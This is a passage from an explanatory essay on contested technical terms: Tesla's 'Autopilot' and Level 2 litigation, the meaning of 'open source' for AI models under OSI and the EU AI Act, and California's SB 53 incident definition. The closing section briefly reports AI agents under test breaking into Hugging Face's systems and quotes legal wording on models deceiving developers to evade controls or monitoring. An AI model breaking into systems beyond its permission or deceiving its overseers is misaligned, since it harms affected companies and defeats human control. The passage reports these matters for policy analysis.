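California was one of them. Its statute covers technology that can drive a car without a human's active control or monitoring, and the regulations of its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) incorporate SAE's Levels 3, 4 and 5 by reference. While Tesla was expanding its system, a company that tested such a car on public roads needed a permit, trained test drivers and $5 million in insurance or similar cover. It also had to report collisions within ten days and tell the DMV each year how often a human had taken over. These rules did not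 cover Level 2 cars, so hundreds of thousands of Tesla owners could use the company's software on public roads without Tesla having to meet any of these requirements.

There is a reasonable case for leaving Level 2 out of the permit requirement. A licensed driver is always responsible, and many ordinary cars now have lane-centring and adaptive cruise control. Requiring permits for all these cars would be expensive and might not make anyone safer. Federal regulators have also required manufacturers to report the more serious Level 2 crashes since 2021. By mid-January 2026, those reports covered more than 2,800 crashes involving Tesla's systems and 108 involving General Motors' systems, the second-highest total, according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute*. These totals are not a fair measure of safety, because Tesla owners drive many more miles with these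 systems and Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically.

The exclusion became a problem because Tesla described the same product differently to the regulator and to customers. In letters to the DMV in late 2020, its lawyers classed a new feature for city streets as Level 2 and said they expected the final version to stay at that level. To get the feature, customers had to buy "Full Self-Driving Capability".

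| Audience | Tesla's description | What Tesla gained |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" | A more attractive car and a paid upgrade |
| California's DMV | Level 2, so not autonomous | No test permits or takeover reports for customers' cars |
| Courts, after a crash | Assistance for a driver who must supervise | An argument that the driver was to blame |

The technical meaning already existed, so Tesla did not have to redefine any word to do this, and it benefited from most buyers not knowing that meaning. Tesla would have needed permits if it had used the ordinary meaning throughout, and it would have had to sell its most expensive software as driver support if it had used the technical meaning throughout.

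Tesla's advertising also raises doubt about whether the product belonged at Level 2. From May 2021, the company's website said the system was "designed to be able to conduct short and long-distance trips" with no action from the person in the driver's seat. J3016 sets the level by design intent, so SAE says it is wrong to class a system meant for Level 4 as Level 2 just because a test driver has to supervise it during development. If Tesla's customers were helping to test a future driverless system, as critics argued, California's permit rules should perhaps have applied to them.

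Tesla could answer that the software it had delivered was meant for a supervising driver, and that the advertisement described something it would deliver later. The DMV told Tesla in January 2022 that it was reconsidering the question, but the case it later pursued was about advertising.

### The California advertising case

Two consumer groups, the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the name "Autopilot" in May 2018. In *CWD and CAS Tesla Autopilot Letter to DMV 2019*, they complained that neither the Commission nor California's DMV had acted, and linked Tesla's claims to three American deaths. The DMV opened an investigation in 2021, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing*. By November 2023 it had filed accusations against Tesla's licences to make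 and sell cars in the state. It objected to both product names and to the sentence about trips with no action required, because the cars could not drive themselves when Tesla published those claims and still cannot.

Tesla's main defence was that nobody could buy or use either product without seeing clear and repeated statements that the car was not autonomous. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024), its lawyers also said the word "capability" meant that the cars would be able to drive themselves after future software updates, not that they could already do so. The administrative law judge, Juliet Cox, refused to dismiss the case on these grounds before hearing the evidence.

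Other defences had less to do with what the words meant. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) reported that Tesla complained the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had waited too long. Tesla also claimed a right to free speech, and Daily Journal's *Tesla says 7th Amendment bans DMV trial over Autopilot advertising* (2025) reported that it claimed a right to a jury. American law does not protect misleading commercial speech, so the free-speech defence depended on showing that the names were not misleading.

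Tesla has often compared its system to an aircraft's autopilot, which holds a course while trained pilots supervise. That technical meaning fits Tesla's product quite well. But most car buyers are not pilots, and in everyday speech someone "on autopilot" is acting without paying attention.

After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the judge sided with the DMV. She found that a reasonable consumer would probably believe that a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" could travel safely without constant human attention. Electrek quotes her view that Tesla's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". Tesla objected that no customer had come forward to complain. TechCrunch's *Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules* reports her answer that the DMV has the power to prevent deception, so it did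 not need to prove that an advertisement had deceived or harmed anyone. She proposed suspending both licences for 30 days because she saw no sign that Tesla would otherwise change the name.

The DMV adopted her findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and gave the company 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

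In January 2026 Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. It now sells the basic feature as "Traffic Aware Cruise Control". In February it stopped selling Full Self-Driving for a one-time price of $8,000, leaving only a subscription at $99 a month. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February that Tesla would keep both licences. Tesla paid no fine under the order, and its customers received no money.

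Four days earlier, Tesla had asked a California court to overturn the decision. It called the ruling "factually wrong" and said the DMV had relied almost entirely on one law professor instead of consumers. heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* also reports Tesla's complaint that nobody had shown actual confusion. Tesla wants to be allowed to use the old names again, and it probably also wants to remove a finding that buyers could cite in their own lawsuits. The court had not announced a hearing date when KFI AM 640 reported the filing.

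Tesla's best argument is its disclosures, which make the case closer than the judge's language suggests. A buyer who reads that the car is not autonomous has learned the most important fact. But under the reasonable-consumer test, small print does not necessarily correct a misleading headline, and the sentence about trips with no action required directly contradicted the warnings.

Later evidence has weakened the argument about "capability". Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, admitted in April 2026 that the computers and cameras installed in millions of cars from early 2019 to early 2023 were not good enough for unsupervised driving. Unless Tesla replaces that hardware, "capability" was wrong for those cars even as a prediction.

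Musk outlined ways to make amends to these owners, but they may have trouble forcing Tesla to pay. In 2025 a federal judge allowed thousands of Californians to sue together over Tesla's claim that its cars had the necessary hardware. On 16 October 2026 an appeals court threw out that order because the plaintiffs could not show that every buyer had seen the claim (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026)). The court did not decide whether the claim was false, and the case continues. The DMV could stop the advertising without finding any deceived customers, but customers who want their money back may now have to prove individually what they saw, and few will hire a lawyer to recover a few thousand dollars.

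### What drivers infer from the name

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, had published a telephone survey on the name in 2019, well before the hearing. Eric Teoh asked 2,005 drivers about the names of five Level 2 systems. The drivers heard only the names, not who made the systems or what they did. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No other name scored above 33%. Six per cent thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

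That is good evidence about the name, because the respondents had almost no other information, but weaker evidence about Tesla owners, who also see the manual and the warnings. Some respondents may have recognised "Autopilot" as Tesla's and remembered news stories about it.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity set up by the American Automobile Association, ran an experiment in 2020 in which 90 people drove a car with the same Level 2 system. Some were told it was called "AutonoDrive" in a briefing that stressed what it could do, and others were told it was called "DriveAssist" in a briefing that stressed its limits. The AutonoDrive group was more likely to overestimate what the system could do, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the name from that of the rest of the briefing.

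In 2022 the Insurance Institute asked about 600 regular users of one of three Level 2 systems whether they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. Among Autopilot users, 42% said they were, compared with 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. The Autopilot users had presumably seen Tesla's warnings, so the warnings had not corrected the impression for a large minority. But the figure was highest, at 53%, among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, which has a much more modest name. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads while a camera checks that they are looking ahead, and the experience of driving this way may matter more than the system's name.

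Together, the studies suggest that the name "Autopilot" raises people's expectations before they use the system, and that the system's behaviour then strongly influences how much they trust it. A better name would probably have helped, but some drivers would still have looked away from the road.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign, went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. It happened eleven months after the consumer groups first complained about the name.

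McGee settled with the victims separately. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo also sued Tesla in federal court. They argued that the carmaker had helped to cause the collision, whereas the drivers who sued General Motors in the 1960s did so over injuries made worse in a collision. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the plaintiffs' lawyers said that Tesla had made drivers inattentive by exaggerating what Autopilot could do, and that the system was defective because it did not recognise the parked vehicle and brake. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much. Tesla blamed McGee, saying that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control.

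In August 2025 the jury put the victims' losses at $129 million and assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, which made Tesla's share of the compensation about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer a few months before, as TechCrunch reported in *Tesla challenges $243 million verdict in Autopilot death trial*. Without the punitive damages, Tesla would have paid less than it would have under that offer.

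By SAE's definition, McGee was still the driver even while he was reaching for his phone. The jury largely agreed, since it gave him two-thirds of the blame. But the Level 2 classification did not determine whether Tesla had encouraged him to neglect his duty to supervise the system, so the jury could still find Tesla partly responsible. No one can say how much the name "Autopilot" contributed to the verdict, because the jurors also accepted that the system was defective.

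Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Tesla argues that the car had no design defect and that Florida law does not make a manufacturer pay for a driver's error (CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*).

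Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) objects to a duty to fit cars with features that are not standard in the industry, which is similar to the argument the tugboat owners made before Learned Hand.

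The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, Electrek reported. They argue that excessive awards discourage innovation. The limit would reduce the total to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in the summer of 2026.

### Laws that control the word

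In 2022, while the DMV case was still pending, California's legislature passed a law that bars carmakers and dealers from naming or advertising a Level 2 feature in language that would lead a reasonable person to believe the car is autonomous. The law, in force since January 2023, also requires the seller to give the buyer a separate notice of what the feature can and cannot do.

This closes part of the gap, because the state now applies its legal definition of "autonomous" to advertising as well as permits. A company that avoids the permit rules by calling its system Level 2 is not allowed to suggest to buyers that the system is something more. But the statute does not list banned words, so a regulator must still argue about what each name implies. The DMV took more than four years to do that for "Autopilot". The statute also leaves the driver responsible for watching the road.

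The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by tying the word to legal responsibility. Under the Act, a car travels "autonomously" if its own equipment controls it and no person is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. That excludes Level 2, much as California's definition does. The government, rather than the manufacturer, makes the final decision on classification. It must authorise each type of vehicle, using safety principles meant to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

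Ministers may then reserve certain words and symbols for authorised vehicles, and using any of them to market other vehicles to the public will be a crime. Because a company could invent a new word, the Act also makes it an offence to use marketing that is likely to confuse people about whether an unauthorised vehicle can safely drive itself. A name like "Autopilot" might fall under this second offence even if ministers never reserved it.

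Authorisation also moves responsibility away from the person in the driver's seat. A company must answer for how the car drives, and while the system is on, that person cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. They must still insure the car, and take over if the system prompts them with enough notice. If the car injures someone while driving itself, the insurer pays first under a 2018 law and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

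If Britain had applied these rules to McGee's journey, he would still have been the driver, because Autopilot would not have qualified for authorisation. But Tesla could not have advertised it as self-driving. To do so, Tesla would have needed a system good enough to be authorised, and would then have had to accept responsibility for the driving. The rules therefore remove most of the advantage of describing one product in two ways.

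The drawback is that a cautious regulator could delay useful systems, and a broad ban on confusing language might catch honest descriptions of a car's features. Regulators elsewhere in Europe have already put some pressure on names. Tesla dropped its "self-driving" branding there in October 2026 to satisfy them, according to Claims Journal. Britain's reserved words will have no effect until regulations are made. In June 2025 the government opened a consultation on which terms to protect, and said it planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

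## "Open source": from software licences to AI models

The people who defined "open source" in 1998 tried to trademark the phrase because their definition was much stricter than the ordinary meaning. They failed, and no government has reserved the phrase as Britain plans to reserve words for self-driving cars. Most people would guess that "open source" means anyone can read a program's source code, the text that programmers write. Under the technical definition, anyone must also be free to change the software, share it, sell it and use it for any purpose. A company can win goodwill by using the phrase in its looser sense, and EU law now gives AI developers another reason to want the label.

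### The 1998 definition

The programmer Richard Stallman had campaigned for these freedoms since the 1980s under the name "free software". Many people thought "free" meant free of charge, and some companies disliked the movement's moral tone. In February 1998, soon after Netscape announced that it would publish its browser's source code, a small group in California adopted "open source" as a friendlier name.

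In 1997 Bruce Perens drafted guidelines for Debian, a volunteer project that builds an operating system, so that it could decide which programs to accept. He later removed the references to Debian, and the result became the Open Source Definition. Perens and Eric Raymond then founded the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves licences that meet the definition. OSI's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) begins by correcting the ordinary meaning of the term: "Open source doesn't just mean access to the source code."

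The definition is a test for licences, and its main conditions are these:

- Anyone may give the software away or sell it as part of a larger collection, without paying a royalty.
- The source code must be available, in the form a programmer would prefer to work on.
- Anyone may modify the software and distribute the result on the same terms.
- The licence may not discriminate against any person or group.
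- The licence may not exclude any field of activity, such as business or genetic research.

The last two conditions mean that a programmer who bans arms manufacturers from using a program has not released it as open source. They also mean that users do not have to check a different list of forbidden purposes for each of the hundreds of components in a large program. Perens wrote in *Analysis of the Open Source Definition* that he had held off revising the definition, despite minor ambiguities, because he wanted people to consider it stable.

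Early copies of the definition carried a trademark symbol after "Open Source", but nobody had registered the mark. Perens had applied for it, and paid the fee himself, while he was at Software in the Public Interest, a non-profit group. Tech Monitor's *Open Source Initiative gives up on trademark* reports that he assigned it to Raymond after moving to OSI, and that his old organisation said it still owned the mark. The dispute stopped mattering in June 1999, when OSI let the application lapse because, as Raymond explained in *Announcement of `OSI Certified Open Source' mark*, there was "virtually no chance" that the US trademark office would register so descriptive a phrase. Trademark law does not usually let one seller own words that competitors need to describe their own goods. Raymond added that OSI's success in making the idea popular was partly to blame.

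OSI proposed a certification mark, "OSI Certified", as a substitute. It could control that mark, but not the two words that everybody used.

### What American courts enforced

Robert Jacobsen managed a free program for controlling model railways. Matthew Katzer, who sold a competing product, copied some of its files without describing his changes or including the licence information, both of which the licence required. According to Stanford CIS (2008), the trial judge thought that Jacobsen's allegations, even if true, amounted only to a breach of contract, partly because the licence was "intentionally broad".

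In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit ruled that the terms of Jacobsen's software licence could support a copyright claim. This was more useful to him than a contract claim because contract damages usually compensate for lost money, and he was giving his software away. A copyright claim could lead to an order to stop copying. The licence allowed people to copy the files "provided that" they met its conditions, and Filewrapper, a law firm's blog, explains that California contract law treats those words as conditional. Someone who ignored the conditions therefore had no permission to copy. The trial judge still refused Jacobsen an immediate injunction, for lack of evidence of irreparable harm, but Katzer settled in 2010 and agreed to pay $100,000.

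*Jacobsen* made open-source licences much easier to enforce, but it did not limit who may use the phrase "open source". The litigation over Neo4j, a widely used database, came closer to doing so.

The makers of the Neo4j database had offered its Enterprise Edition under either a paid licence or the Affero General Public License (AGPL), which OSI has approved. In May 2018 they added the Commons Clause to the free option. The clause barred users without a paid licence from reselling the software or selling certain support services. Six months later they released the next version under a commercial licence only.

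John Mark Suhy, a consultant whose company PureThink had been a Neo4j partner, thought users could delete the clause. Under the AGPL, if a program arrives with a "further restriction", the recipient "may remove that term". Suhy and an associated foundation promoted ONgDB, a version without the clause, as "100% open source". Neo4j sued them for false advertising, among other things.

In May 2021 the trial judge, Edward Davila, held that users could remove only restrictions that a later distributor had added, so Neo4j's own clause had to stay. He therefore found the advertising false, and he found that it mattered to customers because they would care whether they were getting something for free that Neo4j charged for. In *Neo4j, Inc. v. PureThink, LLC* (2022), three Ninth Circuit judges upheld a preliminary injunction and called the claim that ONgDB was a "free and open-source" version of the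 Enterprise Edition "literally false".

The Open Source Initiative (OSI)'s *Court affirms it's false advertising to claim software is Open Source* presented the ruling as confirmation that "open source" is a term of art for software under a particular type of licence. Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer, disagreed. His *The Open Source Initiative Did Not Win Neo4j v. PureThink* (2022) pointed out that neither court had mentioned OSI or its list of approved licences. The two sides had agreed that the truth of the advertising depended on whether Suhy could delete the clause, so the judges never had to define "open source". Davila's order (Northern District of California, 2021) even described the version with the Commons Clause as under "an open source license", which OSI would deny.

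Mitchell is right about what the judges decided. The ruling shows that a company can lose a case for calling software open source, but not that a judge would use the 1998 conditions to define the phrase. It was also an odd victory for OSI, since the losing party had removed a restriction OSI objects to.

OSI itself thought Davila had misread the AGPL. Its *User beware* quotes a note from the licence's drafting that shows concern about original owners who added restrictions, "such as a prohibition on commercial use". Bradley Kühn helped to draft the licence and later testified as an expert for Suhy's side. His *An Erroneous Preliminary Injunction Granted in Neo4j v. PureThink* (2022) argues that the deletion clause would have little purpose if it did not bind the original owner, because other clauses already deal with restrictions added later. Davila answered that a copyright owner can license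 its work on whatever terms it likes. Kühn accepted that, but thought Neo4j had chosen terms that included permission to delete the added restriction.

The case is now over. Davila granted Neo4j further partial summary judgment in October 2023 and awarded it $597,000 in July 2024. An appeal was voluntarily dismissed before any judge ruled on it, according to Kühn (2026), *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware*. Davila's reading therefore binds the parties, but no other court has to follow it. The same clause is already being disputed again. In the spring of 2026 Nextcloud and IONOS removed a requirement to display the original product's logo from their version of the office software Onlyoffice, and Onlyoffice's owner objected.

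### Code, weights and data

The 1998 definition assumes that a program has one source. A programmer writes it, another program converts it into a form a computer can run, and anyone who has the source can study the program, change it and build it again. An AI model has no single equivalent. Its developer writes code that processes a huge collection of text or images and gradually adjusts billions of numbers until the model makes good predictions. Users download these numbers, which are called weights.

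| Component | What is difficult or impossible without it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Running the model, or training it further for a new task |
| Training code | Repeating the developer's method or checking it for mistakes |
| Training data | Finding out what the model learned from, or rebuilding it with some of the data left out |

The weights can arguably be called the "source", because developers who want to adapt a model usually start from them. But anyone who wants to know whether a model learned from a particular hospital's records needs the training data, because nobody can tell by reading the weights, which number 405 billion in the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

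A software company usually owns its source code or has permission to publish it, but an AI developer may have trained its model on millions of web pages and books that belong to other people, which it cannot license to the public. Some of the data may also be private. A rule requiring developers to publish all their training data would therefore exclude many models whose makers would be happy to share everything they own.

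Full disclosure would also be less useful than it is for ordinary software. Meta reported that training the 405-billion-parameter model took about 31 million chip-hours on specialised chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, repeating the training would cost over $60 million, so hardly anyone could afford to rebuild the model. Researchers could still, at much lower cost, search the data for private information or test questions.

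### A Llama licence against the 1998 conditions

Meta has called its Llama models "open source" since 2023. OSI objected that year that the Llama 2 licence did not qualify. The table compares the Llama 4 Community License of April 2025, including the use policy it incorporates by reference, with the 1998 conditions.

| Term in the Llama 4 licence | Condition it bears on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Licensees may copy, modify and share the model without a fee | Free redistribution and modification | Meets it, for those who get a licence |
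| Meta supplies the weights but not the training data | Source code | Disputed |
| Companies with over 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out need separate permission, which Meta may refuse | No discrimination against persons or groups | Fails |
| People who live in the EU, and companies based there, get no licence to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text | No discrimination against persons or groups | Fails |
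| The use policy bans some activities, including military ones | No excluded fields | Fails |
| A model that someone trains on Llama or its output and then distributes must have a name beginning with "Llama" | Names of modified versions | Unclear |

The naming rule is unclear because the 1998 definition lets a licence require modified versions to change their name, but does not address whether a licence can require them to keep it.

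The user threshold affects only a handful of companies, all of which can afford to train their own models. Meta can fairly say that nearly everyone else gets something valuable for free. The geographical restriction is harder to excuse. Meta's April 2025 Llama 4 models were all multimodal, so a small software firm in Lyon had no licence to build on any of them. People in Europe could still use products that firms elsewhere had built with them.

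The same three restrictions would have kept a spreadsheet program from being open source in 1998, so these failures have nothing to do with weights or data. Only the question of training data required a new definition.

### The Open Source AI Definition

OSI published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, after a long public consultation. The definition requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system, for any purpose and without asking permission. To make those freedoms practical, the developer must release the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information". Data information means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

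American medical device regulation uses the same phrase, but here no regulator decides what counts as equivalent. A developer must describe all the data and list what is publicly available and what others can obtain from third parties, even for a fee, but need not publish the data itself. OSI found that a few models already complied, including OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, and Pythia from EleutherAI, a research group, but that Llama 2 did not.

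Meta rejected the definition. A spokesperson told reporters that "there is no single open source AI definition" and that earlier definitions did not cover the complexities of modern models. Meta also said that its use policy protected against harmful uses, and that it was being cautious about disclosing training details while the law was still changing. The point about complexity is fair for training data, but it does not justify the limit on large companies, which protects Meta from competitors and has no obvious connection with safety.

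Free-software campaigners had the opposite complaint. The Software Freedom Conservancy, where Kühn works, said that OSI had eroded the meaning of "open source" by letting developers withhold the data. The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, also held that a machine-learning application is free only if its training data is free too. It accepted that there may be good moral reasons to withhold some data, such as personal medical records. In that case, it said, people might be justified in using the application but should still call it non-free. This approach is sensible because it keeps the definition strict without implying that everyone who falls outside it has done something wrong.

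The Open Source Initiative's (OSI) reply was partly tactical. Jordan Maris, its policy analyst in Brussels, wrote in a discussion of OSI's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules* that lawmakers kept asking about privacy and copyright. He argued that a single copyrighted image in a dataset could make every model trained on it proprietary. "A certain big tech company" had offered lawmakers a simpler answer, that a model was open source if its weights were open. Maris thought that if OSI had waited ten years for a perfect definition, one or two large companies would have written one instead.

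Mark Dingemanse, who studies how open AI models really are, was not fully persuaded. He replied that the categories of "private" data and data available for a fee left companies plenty of room to comply in bad faith. Maris answered only that he so far knew of no system that met the definition while withholding its dataset. That is somewhat reassuring, but the early compliant models mostly came from researchers who wanted to publish their data anyway. A large company that stood to gain from the label would be a better test of the definition.

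### What the EU grants to open-source models

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other developers build into their own products. The Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source models from some of these duties, unless it treats the model as posing "systemic risk" because its capabilities could have especially wide effects. It presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

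| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to developers who build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if the company is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
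| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

The Act has a separate exemption for complete AI systems released under free and open-source licences. This exemption does not cover high-risk uses, prohibited practices, or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots.

To qualify for the exemption, a model must have a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and its developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The Act does not require the developer to release the training data, or even the detailed information about the data that OSI wants. Under the Act's definition, users therefore get permissions similar to those in the 1998 definition, but materials similar to those in an "open weights" release.

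In April 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission to take a strict view of the licence. They included Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act. OSI published their letter, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI* (2025), but did not sign it. The members complained that a few very large companies were calling their models open source while imposing restrictions meant to prevent competition. They named Meta and described Llama as "free and open until a business wants to compete with them". They also objected to missing code and information about training data, and asked the Commission to declare that such systems did not qualify.

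The letter's main point was right, but the members made two mistakes about the licence. They wrote that Meta prohibited the use of Llama to train other AI systems, but Meta had dropped that ban for Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and replaced it with the naming rule. They also wrote that anyone who built a highly successful system on Llama would have to negotiate a special licence. That requirement applies only to companies that already had more than 700 million users when Meta released the model, so a start-up that passes that number later can keep using the version it has.

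The Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licences that limit a model to research or non-commercial use, require a separate commercial licence for particular uses, or impose restrictions once a company has a certain number of users. The last of these matches Llama's threshold almost exactly. Unlike the 1998 definition, the guidelines allow proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. A developer also loses the exemption if it charges for the model or makes access depend on buying another service.

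The Commission did not go as far as the members wanted on training data, and could hardly have, because the Act does not make the exemption depend on such data. The guidelines show how the Commission will enforce the law, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

OSI had already won a different argument with the drafters of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these rules. OSI thought open-source projects could not meet some terms in the first draft, including a requirement to have an acceptable-use policy. A project that complied might have had to forbid some uses, and so would no longer have met OSI's definition of open source. In March 2025 a new draft made such policies optional for every developer. Maris would have been content with an exception for open-source projects alone. Dingemanse pointed out that the broader change would probably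 delight the very large companies with closed models.

### Who gains from a loose reading

If regulators accepted any downloadable model as open source, its developer would save the cost of the documentation and keep the goodwill attached to the name. Competitors that sell closed models would have to prepare documents that Meta did not, and those that publish their data would have done much more work for the same label.

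Downstream developers would probably lose most. Suppose a company with ten employees adapts a model to sort job applications, which the Act treats as a high-risk use. The company must assess the system for bias and document how it works, however much or little the original developer has told it. An ordinary supplier would have to describe the model's capabilities and limitations, but an exempt supplier would not. A truly open model would at least let the company inspect the code and the information about the data, but if an exempt supplier released only the weights under a restrictive licence, the company would have neither these nor the supplier's documentation. The members of Parliament made much the same point about small businesses.

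Authors, photographers and other rights holders have less to lose from the exemption than the letter implied, because the copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory for every model. However, the summary is too general for their needs. The Commission's template covers the main datasets and the most heavily used websites but does not list individual works, so a novelist may still be unable to tell whether a model was trained on her book. A definition of open source that required the data itself would let her find out, but the summary requirement does not depend on the label and applies to closed models too.

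### Whether the exemption explains Meta's wording

Critics of "open-washing", or calling products open source when they do not deserve the label, often suggest that Meta does this with Llama to escape the AI Act. Dingemanse and his colleague Andreas Liesenfeld warned in 2024 that the Act's open-source exemption would create this incentive. Maris's account of a company that urged lawmakers to equate open source with open weights is also consistent with this motive. He plainly meant Meta, since he added that Llama was more restrictive still.

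But Meta announced Llama 2 as open source in July 2023, and negotiators did not agree the exemption for general-purpose models until that December. The Parliament's draft in July exempted open-source components but expressly excluded foundation models such as Llama. Meta could have foreseen the change, but it had other reasons to use the phrase. It had published widely used software under genuine open-source licences for years, and its income came from advertising rather than from selling access to models. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued in July 2024 that openness would help Llama become an industry standard and keep Meta from depending on a competitor's technology.

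The exemption is also worth little for Meta's largest models. A common estimate of training computation multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, that gives:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is nearly four times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so the model would lose the exemption even if its licence fully qualified. The smaller models might benefit from the exemption, but a company of Meta's size can easily afford to comply without it. A company that chose its words mainly to please European regulators would also be unlikely to refuse European businesses a licence to its newest models.

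The exemption therefore cannot explain why Meta began to call Llama open source. It may have given Meta another reason to keep doing so, and to lobby for a loose definition. The evidence for that is circumstantial, and the Commission's guidelines have since made the exemption harder to get.

### "Open weights" and the labels in use

Part of the industry has adopted the more modest term "open-weight". OpenAI used it for two downloadable models released in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which OSI approves for software, but without their training data. OpenAI still named the models "gpt-oss", though "OSS" usually stands for open-source software. Google calls its Gemma family "open models". DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, described its R1 model as open source when it released the weights under a permissive licence in January 2025, also without the training data. The Allen Institute,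 which does publish its training data, calls OLMo "fully open", presumably because "open source" no longer implies that the data is available.

Governments use the terms no more consistently. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged "open-source and open-weight" AI without specifying which models each term covered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prepared with help from experts nominated by some 30 governments, discusses the risks of "open-weight models". That term is better for discussing risk, because anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards, regardless of the licence. European regulators have to keep using "free and open-source" because the Act uses that term. From August 2026 the Commission could fine companies for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, so a developer that wrongly claims the exemption now risks a fine as well as criticism.

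"Open weights" is more accurate than "open source" for most of these models, but buyers can misunderstand it too. It means that they can download a model, not that they may use it. Both Llama 4 and gpt-oss have open weights. The software firm in Lyon may build a product on gpt-oss and sell it, but Meta's licence gives it no right to do the same with Llama 4.

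## "Critical safety incident": AI agents that broke into other companies' systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar events within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. California already had a law, the first of its kind in the United States, requiring AI developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state. State officials decided that the break-in did not meet the legal definition, although most people would probably use the term for a break-in by unsupervised software. A few weeks before the governor signed the bill, legislators had removed the wording most likely to cover it.

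### The four parts of the definition

The law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It covers "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), any of these is a critical safety incident:

1. Someone gets at a frontier model's weights without authorisation, or alters or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
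2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

"Catastrophic risk" has its own definition, in two halves. The first is about size. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The second is about what the model does. It must do one of the following:

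- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- evade the control of its developer or user
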